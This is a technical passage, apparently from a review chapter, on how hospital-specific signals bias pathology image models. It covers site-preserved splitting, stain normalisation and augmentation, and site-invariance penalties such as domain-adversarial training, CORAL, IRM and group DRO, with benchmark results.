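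If there are too few sites for good folds, a developer can instead compare patients only with others from the same site. These patients share the site signature, so a model can't use it to rank them. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) did this for probes on five foundation models, using TCGA site codes with at least five positive and five negative patients. The AUROC for tumour mutational burden, the number of mutations in a tumour, dropped from 0.84–0.88 to 0.60–0.69. For TP53 mutations, it dropped by only 0.03 to 0.05. Each code covers a single cancer type, so the comparison also removes any advantage from recognising the cancer type. That could explain much of the drop for mutational burden, which differs widely between cancers.

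A more basic objection is that preserved-site splitting can hide real biology. Suppose a mutation produces a distinctive tissue pattern in one group of patients, and only one hospital treats that group. Since all of that hospital's data goes into either training or testing, a model either can't learn the pattern or is never tested on it. Howard and colleagues accept this limitation. An ordinary split wouldn't solve the problem, since a high score could come from the pattern or from the hospital's stain. Telling which would require similar patients from a second hospital.

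No way of splitting the data helps when site and label coincide completely. Jaeckle and colleagues criticise an earlier study of childhood gut disease for this overlap. Its images of coeliac disease and normal tissue came from one American institution, while its images of environmental enteropathy came from hospitals in Pakistan and Zambia. Holding out the American institution would leave no coeliac or normal images for training.

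The same problem affects any TCGA cancer type that came from a single site. *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (2026) classifies cancers from gene activity instead of images. Its researchers kept all samples with the same site code in one fold and listed single-site cancer types separately because they could not test them fairly. They decided in advance to count a fall in balanced accuracy of more than 0.03 as substantial.

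### What studies report

Researchers have often been slow to adopt these methods. *Artificial Intelligence in Ovarian Cancer Histopathology* (2023), a systematic review, found that researchers had used cross-validation for 39 of 80 model outcomes and independent ovarian cancer data for only seven. Some later studies test by site but give the results little prominence. In *Cancer drug sensitivity prediction from routine histology images* (2024), Dawood, Vu and colleagues predicted sensitivity to 427 drugs from TCGA breast cancer slides. Their main results come from ordinary five-fold cross-validation, and the leave-one-site-out results are in the supplement.

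The term "site-stratified" can also be ambiguous. *Morphological Prototyping for Unsupervised Slide Representation Learning in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports "site-stratified" five-fold testing on TCGA, along with tests on two external collections. Some researchers use the term to mean keeping each site in one fold. In statistics, stratifying by site normally means the opposite, spreading every site evenly across the folds, and Howard and colleagues use it in that sense for their site-recognition experiment. A paper should state whether any site appears in both training and test data.

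Published recommendations are stricter than much of this practice. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* (Couture, 2022) advises never training and validating on patients from the same medical centre. *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer*, a review, recommends splitting the data by patient before any tiling, colour standardisation, feature selection or tuning. It then recommends testing on whole centres left out of training, followed by a final test of the unchanged model on external patients, ideally from a later period.

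Leakage can also enter through model selection. If a developer holds out whole sites for the final test but compares candidate models on patients from the training sites, the comparison will favour models that use those sites' signatures. The final score will still be valid for the chosen model, but the developer may have discarded one that would have done better at a new hospital. Splitting the inner validation data by site as well avoids this.

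Zhang and colleagues want papers to list every dataset used in training, including the data used to pretrain the image model, and to state what share of test patients and test sites also appear in those datasets. For public datasets such as TCGA, this requires only matching identifiers. It is much harder for foundation models, because developers often don't disclose their pretraining data. A test hospital left out of the classifier's training data may therefore still have been in the data used to pretrain the model that produced the embeddings.

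## Standardising and varying stain colour

Splitting data by site gives a better estimate of a model's accuracy, but it doesn't improve the model. The most common attempts to improve the model change the colours of the images. Stain normalisation recolours every image to match a reference, in training and in use. Colour augmentation recolours the training images at random, so that colour stops predicting the label. Both can make a model more accurate at hospitals whose staining wasn't in the training data, but neither removes the site signature.

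### Matching colour means and spreads

Reinhard normalisation comes from computer graphics, where it gives one picture the colours of another. The software converts the image from red, green and blue into three channels that vary more independently: brightness, yellow–blue and red–green. In each channel, it shifts and stretches the values until their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ match those of the reference:

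$$x' = \mu_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_{\text{image}}}\,(x - \mu_{\text{image}})$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the reference has 0.20 and 0.05. A pixel at 0.40 lies one standard deviation above the mean, so its new value is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

Reinhard normalisation is fast and needs no training, but it ignores what the image shows. A tile of dense tumour is mostly blue-purple, while a tile of connective tissue is mostly pink. The method gives both the same average colour, so it can remove a real difference between them.

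### Separating the two dyes

Macenko normalisation instead estimates how much haematoxylin and eosin each pixel contains. Brightness doesn't measure this directly. If a layer of dye lets half the light through, a second identical layer halves it again, so brightness falls exponentially as dye accumulates. This is the Beer-Lambert law. Taking the logarithm gives the optical density, which is proportional to the amount of dye:

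$$OD = -\log_{10}\left(\frac{I}{I_0}\right)$$

Here $I_0$ is the light entering the tissue and $I$ is the light that comes through. The densities of two dyes in the same pixel add up. In *Quantification of histochemical staining by color deconvolution*, Ruifrok and Johnston (2001) used this property to calculate the amount of each dye. They described each dye by its stain vector, the relative densities it produces in red, green and blue. They measured this vector on slides that contained only that dye.

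A fixed vector is often slightly wrong, because a dye's colour depends on its manufacturer, its storage and how the laboratory applies it. Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues, in *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis* (2009), therefore estimated the vectors from each slide. With the final recolouring, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Convert every pixel to optical density and discard those below 0.15, which contain almost no dye.
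2. Treat the remaining pixels as points in three dimensions, one for each colour. With only two dyes, the points lie close to a plane. Singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the points extend furthest, identifies this plane.
3. Project the points onto the plane and measure the angle of each. They form a fan, with mostly haematoxylin at one edge and mostly eosin at the other.
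4. Take the 1st and 99th percentiles of the angles as the two stain vectors. The outermost points would be too sensitive to noise.
5. Use the vectors to calculate the amount of each dye in every pixel.
6. Find the 99th percentile of each dye's amounts, and rescale the amounts so that this percentile matches the reference.
7. Combine the new amounts with the reference's stain vectors and convert the result back to red, green and blue.

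For example, take a purple pixel with red, green and blue values of 99, 49 and 158 on a scale where white is 255. Suppose the slide's stain vectors equal those that Ruifrok and Johnston measured, (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) for haematoxylin and (0.07, 0.99, 0.11) for eosin. The pixel's optical densities are then approximately

$$(0.411,\ 0.716,\ 0.208) \approx 0.60\,(0.65,\ 0.70,\ 0.29) + 0.30\,(0.07,\ 0.99,\ 0.11)$$

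so it contains 0.60 units of haematoxylin and 0.30 of eosin. Suppose the 99th percentiles are 1.20 for haematoxylin and 0.60 for eosin on this slide, but 0.80 and 0.90 on the reference. Rescaling gives 0.60 × 0.80/1.20 = 0.40 units of haematoxylin and 0.30 × 0.90/0.60 = 0.45 of eosin. If the reference's vectors are (0.55, 0.76, 0.35) and (0.10, 0.95, 0.30), the pixel changes as follows:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
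|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixel | 99 | 49 | 158 |
| Original optical density | 0.411 | 0.716 | 0.208 |
| New optical density | 0.265 | 0.732 | 0.275 |
| Normalised pixel | 139 | 47 | 135 |

The pixel becomes redder, as if a laboratory that used less haematoxylin and more eosin had stained it.

Step 6 works only if differences in the 99th percentile come from the laboratory. If one patient's nuclei contain more DNA and take up more haematoxylin, the rescaling removes that difference too. Macenko and colleagues reported that correction separated melanoma cells from the cells of benign moles more clearly, but they had only five melanoma slides and seven mole slides.

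### Vahadane's method and generative transfer

Vahadane normalisation also separates the dyes, but finds the stain vectors and dye amounts together by repeatedly adjusting both. It allows no negative amounts and favours solutions in which most pixels contain mainly one dye. This suits H&E, where the two dyes mostly stain different parts of the tissue. But the search can settle on a poor solution. Macenko and colleagues noted that an earlier, related method sometimes produced two purple stain vectors unless users adjusted the data.

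Generative methods learn the recolouring from examples. In CycleGAN, a generator network recolours images from laboratory A to resemble those from laboratory B, while a second network is trained to distinguish the results from real B images. Another generator converts the recoloured images back, and training penalises any difference from the originals, so the method doesn't need pictures of the same tissue from both laboratories. Pix2pix needs matched pairs, which developers usually create by converting reference images to grey. The network is then trained to restore their colour.

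A generator can change more than colour. It produces a new image, and the second network rewards anything that makes the image look typical of laboratory B, including tissue structures that are more common there. The penalty on the return conversion discourages such changes but doesn't rule them out.

Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) saw some of these errors in *Staining normalization in histopathology*. They sent 3 µm sections from the same blocks of skin, kidney and colon to 66 laboratories in 11 countries for routine H&E staining. They then scanned all the slides on one machine, so the differences between the images came almost entirely from staining. One version of CycleGAN put artefacts into empty areas of fatty tissue, and one version of Pix2pix turned some muscle-cell nuclei red. Among the traditional methods, Macenko normalisation turned some red blood cells blue, and Vahadane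 normalisation removed the haematoxylin colour completely.

Matching the reference's colours did not always make the images more similar in other respects. Six of the eight methods brought the skin images closer to the reference on all four of the study's colour measures, and seven did so for kidney. But for both tissues, six of the eight increased the distance between the images' higher-level features, as measured by a network trained on ordinary photographs. Histogram matching, which copies the full distribution of each colour channel, did best overall. The study's design favoured this method because every section came from the same blocks and so had nearly the same mix of tissue. The design also put the generative methods at a disadvantage because they had very few slides to learn from.

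To test whether colour normalisation adds false texture, Jabar, Torkpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology*, painted parts of tiles almost white, normalised the tiles with 11 methods and examined the painted areas. Three generative methods, Pix2pix, StainGAN and SAStainDiff, visibly changed the colour of 56% to 99% of the painted pixels and added texture to them. Reinhard normalisation tinted all of the painted area but added no texture. Vahadane normalisation left it white, although in Khan and colleagues' study it had usually turned the background pink. A method's behaviour may therefore depend on the software, the reference image and whether it processes tiles or whole slides.

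Common scores for preserving tissue structure can also mislead, because they compare the normalised image with the original, so methods that change little score highly. In Khan and colleagues' study, Vahadane normalisation had the highest structural scores (0.967 to 0.995, where 1 means identical) even though it lost the haematoxylin.

### Varying colour during training

Augmentation changes the training images, differently each time the network trains on them, but leaves new patients' images unaltered. One common version shifts hue and saturation. Another, designed for H&E, separates the dyes using fixed stain vectors, randomly changes the amount of each, and recombines them.

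The random changes must be large compared with the differences between hospitals. Suppose slides from hospital A have an eosin level of 0.50 and slides from hospital B have 0.60. Random shifts of up to 0.05 in either direction give ranges of 0.45–0.55 and 0.55–0.65, so eosin still identifies the hospital. Shifts of up to 0.20 give overlapping ranges of 0.30–0.70 and 0.40–0.80. The best possible guess of the hospital from eosin is right only 62.5% of the time.

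*Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (Tellez, Litjens and colleagues, 2019), an influential early comparison, trained 760 networks on slides from Radboud and tested them on nine external datasets. The tasks were finding metastases, dividing cells and prostate epithelium, and classifying colorectal tissue. The table shows some of the AUROCs and the average rank of each combination of augmentation and normalisation among the 38 tested.

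| Normalisation | Augmentation | Lymph nodes, Utrecht | Prostate, public dataset | Colorectal tissue, Dutch laboratory | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | rotation and mirroring only | 0.406 | 0.624 | 0.556 | 37.6 |
| None | light variation of each dye | 0.968 | 0.879 | 0.973 | 1.2 |
| Macenko | rotation and mirroring only | 0.902 | 0.791 | 0.903 | 32.8 |
| Macenko | strong variation of hue and saturation | 0.943 | 0.867 | 0.961 | 13.9 |
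| Neural network | light variation of hue and saturation | 0.965 | 0.872 | 0.980 | 3.9 |
| Greyscale | brightness and contrast, no colour | 0.961 | 0.851 | 0.972 | 12.2 |

The neural network in the fifth row is the researchers' own normalisation method, which they trained to restore heavily recoloured images to their original appearance. Macenko normalisation alone was much better than using neither normalisation nor augmentation, but augmentation alone was better still. Neither of the two traditional normalisation methods outranked greyscale, whatever augmentation was used. Tellez and colleagues concluded that developers should always vary colour in training and could omit normalisation with little loss of performance. Augmentation also adds no work once the model is in use, whereas normalising one slide took from 22 minutes to more than three and a half hours on their equipment.

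The best choice still varied between datasets. On colorectal images from Heidelberg, one traditional method scored 0.945, while the combination with the best overall rank scored 0.895.

All the training slides came from one hospital, so these networks could not learn a shortcut based on differences between hospitals. The experiment shows that augmentation helps a model cope with an unfamiliar stain, but not that it stops a model from using a hospital's stain to predict the label. Light augmentation may have been enough only because the training data contained no stain differences between hospitals to hide.

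A more recent comparison suggests that the choice of normalisation method often matters little. Jabar and colleagues trained one network per method to find and classify cell nuclei in tissue from 19 organs, then tested each on six other datasets. The methods' average scores were all between 0.33 and 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines detecting nuclei with outlining them. Scores varied much more between datasets, but the datasets also differed in magnification, tissue type and annotation, which colour correction can't fix. All 66 tests used normalised images, so the comparison doesn't show whether normalisation was better than none.

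The choice of network also affects how much normalisation appears to help. *SemaNorm* (2026), which proposes a newer normalisation method, deliberately uses a stain-sensitive network in its experiment, because a more robust one could hide differences between methods.

### The site signal that remains

A model can become more accurate at a new hospital and still recognise the ones it was trained on. Networks trained by Howard and colleagues still identified the hospital after normalisation, with an average AUROC above 0.85 in every cancer. Greyscale conversion lowered the AUROC most. The average red, green and blue values still differed significantly between sites after every method, so the colour correction was incomplete.

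Foundation models gave similar results. Kömen and colleagues applied Reinhard and Macenko normalisation before computing embeddings with nine models. For most models, linear probes still identified the hospital with more than 80% accuracy among five TCGA sites and more than 97% between the two Camelyon16 hospitals.

Normalisation reduced the harm somewhat. Without colour correction, 36% of the predictable traits in Howard and colleagues' tests stopped being predictable under preserved-site splitting. The share was 27% with Reinhard normalisation and 18% with Macenko normalisation. This could mean that the networks relied less on the site, or that they recognised real tissue features more easily in an unfamiliar stain. Ancestry predictions still became much less accurate in several cancers with either method. In Kömen and colleagues' tumour experiment, normalisation could not raise accuracy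 above chance when hospital and label coincided completely.

### Why texture, sharpness and compression remain

Reinhard and Macenko normalisation set their parameters for an image, then recolour each pixel based only on that pixel's colour. But many site differences lie in how neighbouring pixels relate to each other.

Adjusting colour doesn't remove differences in blur between scanners. Across the edge of a nucleus, a sharp scanner might record brightness values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, while a less sharp one records 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Halving every value darkens both images, but the first edge is still abrupt and the second still gradual. JPEG compression leaves similar traces because it processes an image in small square blocks and discards fine detail within each, which later colour changes can't restore.

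The same reasoning helps explain Howard and colleagues' texture results. Angular second moment, the measure of even texture introduced earlier, depends only on how common each pairing of neighbouring grey levels is, not on the levels themselves. If normalisation turns every pixel of grey level 100 into level 120, each pairing is as common as before, so the measure doesn't change. Real colour normalisation doesn't swap grey levels this neatly, because different colours can end up as the same grey. Still, angular second moment remained the measure that differed most between sites in most of the cancers, whichever normalisation method the researchers used. They advise against forcing texture to match as well, because texture also reflects the biology of the tumour.

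Normalisation can also create new differences. Jabar and colleagues normalised tiles with folds or blurred areas, then normalised the same tiles with these defects painted over. The colour of healthy nuclei elsewhere in the tile differed between the two versions, especially with Reinhard normalisation and histogram matching, which calculate their parameters from the whole tile. If one hospital's slides have more folds, normalisation could therefore give its healthy tissue a slightly different colour. Removing damaged tiles first reduces this risk.

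*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that colour methods also don't directly address differences in scanner optics, resolution and image-processing software. Other approaches can target these differences, such as penalising site information during training or fine-tuning on matched images of the same tissue from several scanners.

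Colour methods are still worth using. They help most when an unfamiliar stain makes real tissue features harder to recognise, and they may also make a model less likely to learn a shortcut. Howard and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to use biological features when stain differences are subtler, which fits the earlier finding that networks tend to use features that are easy to extract.

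### When colour is part of the diagnosis

Some colour differences come from the disease. In *Beyond Morphology*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) trained simple classifiers on colour statistics from breast, colon and lung images, without shape or texture information. The classifiers reached up to 89% accuracy on two-class tasks, such as benign versus malignant, and up to 74% on tasks with more classes.

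Kheiri and colleagues give two possible reasons why colour alone can predict the label. Malignant nuclei tend to contain more DNA and so take up more haematoxylin, which makes tumour tissue darker and bluer. If one hospital supplied most of the cancers, its stain would also predict the label. High accuracy from colour alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The choice of classes can also contribute. In one of the colon tasks, the "normal" class included fat and empty background, which are pale whether or not the patient has cancer.

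Greyscale conversion hides the site better than the other methods do, but it also discards diagnostic colour. Tellez and colleagues' greyscale networks performed only moderately well, which suggests that colour contained useful information even in tasks that depend mainly on shape. Strong augmentation has a similar drawback, because it teaches a model to ignore the amount of haematoxylin even when that amount reflects the disease.

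Normalisation can remove diagnostic differences in colour, and how much it removes depends partly on whether developers apply it to tiles or to whole slides. Suppose tumour nuclei on a slide contain 1.5 times as much haematoxylin as normal nuclei. If the software rescales each tile separately, a tumour tile and a normal tile end up with the same maximum haematoxylin value, and the difference disappears. If it calculates one scaling factor for the whole slide, the ratio of 1.5 remains. Differences between patients are harder to preserve, because a patient with unusually dark nuclei and a laboratory that stains heavily can produce the same overall colour. Telling them apart requires a reference that doesn't depend on the patient's disease, such as control tissue stained in the same batch.

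## Training a model to ignore the site

Colour methods can only remove differences that developers know how to imitate or correct. A more general approach leaves the images alone and adds a penalty to the training loss that grows when the model treats hospitals differently:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{penalty}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for the diagnosis, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers don't have to specify whether the hospitals' images differ in stain, sharpness or compression. But the penalty applies to biological differences between hospitals as well as technical ones, so it may also remove useful information about the disease.

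### What each method penalises

Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier, which learns to identify the hospital from the embedding. This site classifier minimises its own loss, $L_{\text{site}}$, while the network that produces the embeddings minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{site}}$$

The embedding network's loss is therefore lowest when the diagnosis is easy to predict and the hospital is hard to predict. Developers usually implement this with gradient reversal. Each classifier passes back a gradient that shows how the embeddings should change to reduce that classifier's loss. The software multiplies the site classifier's gradient by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the embedding network, so the embeddings change in a way that makes the hospital harder to identify. This trains the embeddings against only one site classifier, so a new probe trained on the finished embeddings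 may still identify the hospital.

Distribution matching instead penalises a measured distance between two hospitals' embeddings. One version, CORAL, compares their means $\mu$ and covariances $C$, which describe how the numbers in the embedding vary together. Up to constant factors, its penalty is

$$\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2+\lVert C_A-C_B\rVert^2$$

CORAL misses other differences. If a number in the embedding is always −1 or 1 at hospital A, equally often, and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 at hospital B, the penalty is zero. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this. It first applies a function $\phi$ that expands each embedding $z$ into many more features, then compares the averages:

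$$\text{MMD}^2=\left\lVert\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i\phi(z_i^A)-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_j\phi(z_j^B)\right\rVert^2$$

With a suitable $\phi$, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows the embeddings to differ between hospitals but requires the same classifier to be the best one at each. If $R_h$ is the loss at hospital $h$ and $w$ is a factor that scales the model's output $f$, the usual penalty is

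$$\sum_h\left\lVert\nabla_w R_h(w f)\big|_{w=1}\right\rVert^2$$

The gradient is zero when rescaling the output would not reduce that hospital's loss. A stain that indicates cancer at one hospital and normal tissue at another violates the requirement. A real tissue feature can also violate it if the hospitals have different shares of cancer. In the earlier two-hospital example, the feature's presence meant a 97% chance of cancer at hospital A and 31% at hospital B.

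Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Which rule does better can depend on how the groups are defined. In the two-hospital example, if each hospital is a group, the site rule (predicting the diagnosis from the site alone) has a 10% error rate in both groups, compared with 20% for the tissue rule. If the groups combine hospital and diagnosis, the site rule gets every cancer from B wrong, while the tissue rule gets only 20% wrong in every group.

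All these methods require a label showing which hospital supplied each training image, but they differ in the other data they need. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes domain adaptation, which uses some images from the target hospital, from domain generalisation, which uses none.

| Method | Diagnoses needed in training | Can use unlabelled images from the target hospital |
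|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial | from at least one hospital | yes |
| CORAL and MMD | from at least one hospital | yes |
| IRM | from at least two hospitals | no |
| Group DRO | from every group | no |

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* notes that these penalties also usually produce a model for a single task. It instead uses matched scans of the same tissue to adapt a foundation model for many tasks.

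### The cost of making predictions independent of site

In their basic forms, adversarial training and distribution matching are designed to produce embeddings with the same distribution at every hospital. Any prediction made from such embeddings also has the same distribution at every hospital, which is harmful when the proportion of cancer cases differs between hospitals.

In the two-hospital example, 90% of A's slides and 10% of B's show cancer. If predictions are independent of site, the model labels the same share $q$ of slides as cancer at both. At A, it must miss at least $0.9-q$ of the slides, because it labels too few as cancer. At B, at least $q-0.1$ must be false alarms. The error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ therefore satisfy

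$$\begin{aligned}e_A&\ge 0.9-q\\e_B&\ge q-0.1\\e_A+e_B&\ge 0.8\end{aligned}$$

With equal numbers of slides from each hospital, accuracy can't exceed 60%, however clear the tissue evidence is, while the tissue rule reaches 80%. In general, the error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least the difference in prevalence between them.

A perfect classifier violates the independence requirement because it labels 90% of hospital A's slides and 10% of hospital B's as cancer. Anyone who saw only its predictions could guess the hospital correctly 90% of the time. A strong adversarial penalty would therefore push the model away from correct answers. Developers can avoid this by sampling the training images so that every hospital has the same proportion of cancer slides, if each hospital has enough slides with and without cancer.

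### Matching within each class

The alternative is to require independence only among images with the same diagnosis:

$$P(\hat y\mid y,\text{site})=P(\hat y\mid y)$$

Here $y$ is the true diagnosis and $\hat y$ the prediction. A perfect classifier meets this condition whatever the prevalence. The tissue rule does too, because it labels 80% of cancers and 20% of normal slides as cancer at both hospitals.

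The condition requires a diagnosis, or a good guess at one, for every image that training compares. It also requires each diagnosis to appear at more than one hospital, so it can't help when each diagnosis comes from a different hospital.

Even then, images with the same label may differ for biological reasons. Jahanifar and colleagues give the example of cancer cells from early-stage and late-stage patients. If one hospital treats mostly early cancers and another mostly late ones, matching the two hospitals' cancer images removes signs of stage that might help the diagnosis. Pathologists at different hospitals may also use different criteria to label images, and matching the images can't correct inconsistent labels.

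In *xDEEP-MSI*, Bustos, Payá and colleagues (2021) used within-class adversarial training to predict microsatellite instability from colorectal cancer samples. Of the patients from one hospital in Alicante, 34% had the condition, compared with 7.4% in EPICOLON, a project that covered 25 Spanish hospitals. If the predictions had been fully independent of the source, the error rates for the two sources would therefore have summed to at least 26.6%.

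The researchers penalised three kinds of information: the project, the patient and the glass slide, which held samples from many patients. Separate classifiers learned to predict each factor $b$ from the embedding. The embedding network minimised

$$L_{\text{MSI}}+\lambda\sum_b\text{corr}^2(b,\hat b)$$

where $\hat b$ is the prediction of the factor. Each of these classifiers raised its own correlation as far as it could, while the embedding network lowered it. They trained only on tumours without microsatellite instability, so the difference in prevalence gave them no help. This doesn't directly penalise site information that appears only in the other tumours.

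The model reached an AUROC of 0.87 for tiles and 0.90 for patients. Because the patients came from the same two sources as the training data, these figures don't show whether the penalty would help at a new hospital.

### When site differences carry useful information

Prevalence is one reason to keep some differences between hospitals. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) describes another in data from Camelyon17, the five-hospital successor to the two-hospital Camelyon16. At two of the three training hospitals, most patients had an earlier stage of lymph node involvement, while nearly half at the third had a later stage. Tumour features linked to stage therefore vary between hospitals, but they also help a model recognise cancer at a new hospital.

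They analysed this problem in a linear model in which each hospital has some useful characteristics and some misleading ones. For an approach that randomises all of these characteristics, the expected extra error at new hospitals, compared with the best possible model, is

$$K=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance between hospitals, $\gamma^2$ is its ratio to the variance within them, and $\beta$ contains the true weights of the useful characteristics. The expression doesn't include the number of training hospitals, so adding more doesn't help. Ordinary training on $D$ hospitals with $p$ such characteristics gives an extra error of at least $K(1-D/p)$ when $D$ is smaller than $p$, which is $0.90K$ for 50 hospitals and 505 characteristics. If developers randomise only the misleading characteristics, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion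 to $(\log D)/D$ once there are enough hospitals.

The theory assumes unlimited images from each hospital. In a simulation with only 5,000 examples and few hospitals, randomising everything worked better than ordinary training, probably because it prevented some overfitting. The theoretical result also concerns altered training data, so it shows the harm from complete invariance but not the effect of a mild adversarial or CORAL penalty.

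### Results on Camelyon17-WILDS

The best-known test of these methods in pathology is Camelyon17-WILDS, one of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled in *WILDS* to test models on data from new sources. It contains about 450,000 tiles from 50 lymph node slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of a tile contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, and a fourth is used to choose between models. The fifth is the test hospital, which the researchers selected because its tiles looked the most distinctive.

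They trained a standard image network from scratch, without varying the colour. Each method ran ten times with different random seeds.

| Method | Validation tiles from training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Test hospital (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% (6.4) |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% (7.7) |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% (8.1) |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% (7.3) |

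None of the methods beat ordinary training at the test hospital. CORAL was clearly worse. IRM was less clearly worse, and the gap for group DRO is well within the variation between random seeds. That variation also doesn't include the uncertainty from testing at one hospital with only ten slides.

The drop from 93.2% to 70.3% probably overstates the effect of changing hospitals, because the validation tiles from the training hospitals came from the same 30 slides as the training tiles. Higher accuracy on the test hospital is possible, though. When Koh and colleagues moved one of its slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

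Every hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles, so the hospital alone can't predict the label, and differences in prevalence can't explain why the penalties failed. The benchmark therefore mainly tests how well a model performs on unfamiliar slides, not whether a penalty stops it from using hospital prevalence as a shortcut. Slides within a hospital may still differ in both colour and their share of tumour tiles, and Gao and colleagues report that stain colour correlates with the label in the training set.

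The penalties did no better on cell images. In RxRx1-WILDS, where models identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments cells received, ordinary training reached 29.9% accuracy on new experimental batches, compared with 28.4% for CORAL, 23.0% for group DRO and 8.2% for IRM. The batches used different cell lines, so making their embeddings alike may also have removed biological differences.

### Comparison with stain augmentation

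Later studies of Camelyon17-WILDS compared some of these penalties with random variation of the two dyes. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) also tested a method that searches for the stain change that most increases the model's loss, then trains on the changed image. Unlike domain-adversarial training, this method uses no site classifier.

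| Method | Koh and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Hong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3% | 65.2% | 63.9% |
| Domain-adversarial | – | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 62.3% | – |
| IRM | 64.2% | 62.4% | – |
| Group DRO | 68.4% | – | – |
| Random stain variation | – | 90.5% | 88.4% |
| Worst-case stain variation | – | – | 93.9% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the training settings differed and Hong describes the score as an average over slides instead of tiles. But within each study, stain variation beat the penalties by about 19 points or more. Domain-adversarial training did slightly worse than ordinary training in one study and better in Hong's, though that gain is uncertain because ordinary training had a standard deviation of 11.3 points over five seeds.

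The evidence that worst-case variation beats random variation is weaker, because the gap was 5.5 points and the random version had a standard deviation of 7.3. Hong set the range of stain changes from 1,000 training images. The statistical guarantee that a new hospital's stain will fall within this range holds only if the hospital's images statistically resemble the training images, which they may not. The range was also very wide, allowing each dye's amount to fall almost to zero or nearly double.

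Stain augmentation has an advantage on this benchmark because its hospitals differ mainly in stain, and developers built that knowledge into the method. A model trained with a general penalty has to learn what to ignore from three training hospitals. Varying dye amounts would be less suited to differences in sharpness or compression. The studies didn't combine penalties with stain augmentation, so a penalty might still remove some of the site differences that augmentation leaves.

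Jahanifar and colleagues compared 28 algorithms on MIDOG22, a dataset for recognising dividing cells across different sources. Stain augmentation was again among the best methods, but they concluded that no single algorithm suits every problem.

The starting network can matter more than either approach. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, and reached 96.0% on Camelyon17-WILDS without stain augmentation and 97.1% with it. Augmentation had added 25 points in their networks trained from scratch. Results from small networks may therefore be a poor guide to whether a penalty would help a modern pretrained model.

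### How validation data changes the comparison

Developers have to choose the strength $\lambda$ of each penalty and when to stop training. Choosing these settings on images from the training hospitals has the drawback described earlier for model selection in general. It also tends to select a weak penalty, because a strong one usually lowers accuracy at those hospitals. A comparison that uses these settings may therefore understate how well the method can work.

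Koh and colleagues measured part of this effect with ordinary training on Camelyon17-WILDS:

| Data used to choose the model | Accuracy at training hospitals | Accuracy at test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 98.7% | 65.8% |
| Fourth hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |

A model chosen using validation data from the training hospitals looked almost perfect on that data, but scored 4.5 points lower at the test hospital than one chosen using data from another hospital. The difference is modest compared with the variation between random seeds. Koh and colleagues also cite earlier work on photographs and drawings in which validation data from the training sources led to better choices, so using another source isn't always better.

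Choosing settings by their scores at a separate validation hospital can mislead developers too. CORAL and IRM both scored higher than ordinary training at the fourth hospital and lower at the fifth. Koh and colleagues had used scores at the fourth hospital to choose the penalty strength, and for both methods they ended up with the weakest penalty they tried. They also found that models trained with identical settings could have similar scores at the fourth hospital and very different scores at the fifth. With more hospitals, developers could hold out each training hospital in turn and choose the settings that work best on average, so the choice would depend less on one hospital's stain.

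Jahanifar and colleagues selected their models on data from the training sources, so their ranking may be biased against methods that need a strong penalty. Selecting models with labels from the test hospital would create the opposite problem, because the developer would choose settings that happen to suit that hospital.

An easier partial remedy is to vary the stain in the validation images as well. *A Laplacian Pyramid Based Generative H&E Stain Augmentation Network* (2023) did this because its validation data contained few stain appearances. Varying the stain makes validation more sensitive to unfamiliar colours, but not to other differences between hospitals.

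### Using unlabelled images from the target hospital

Developers who know which hospital will use a model can often get unlabelled images from that hospital. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, used such images to fine-tune two foundation models, UNI and CONCH-v1.5. They applied a class-wise version of MMD, which compares the source and target hospitals separately for each cancer subtype. They used the known labels at the source hospital and the model's own predictions as provisional labels at the target.

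The experiments covered every pairing of source and target hospital among six TCGA hospitals for lung cancer subtypes and three for kidney cancer subtypes. Each hospital supplied 300 tiles, split equally between the classes. The figures are average balanced accuracies for tiles.

| | Lung, UNI | Lung, CONCH-v1.5 | Kidney, UNI | Kidney, CONCH-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
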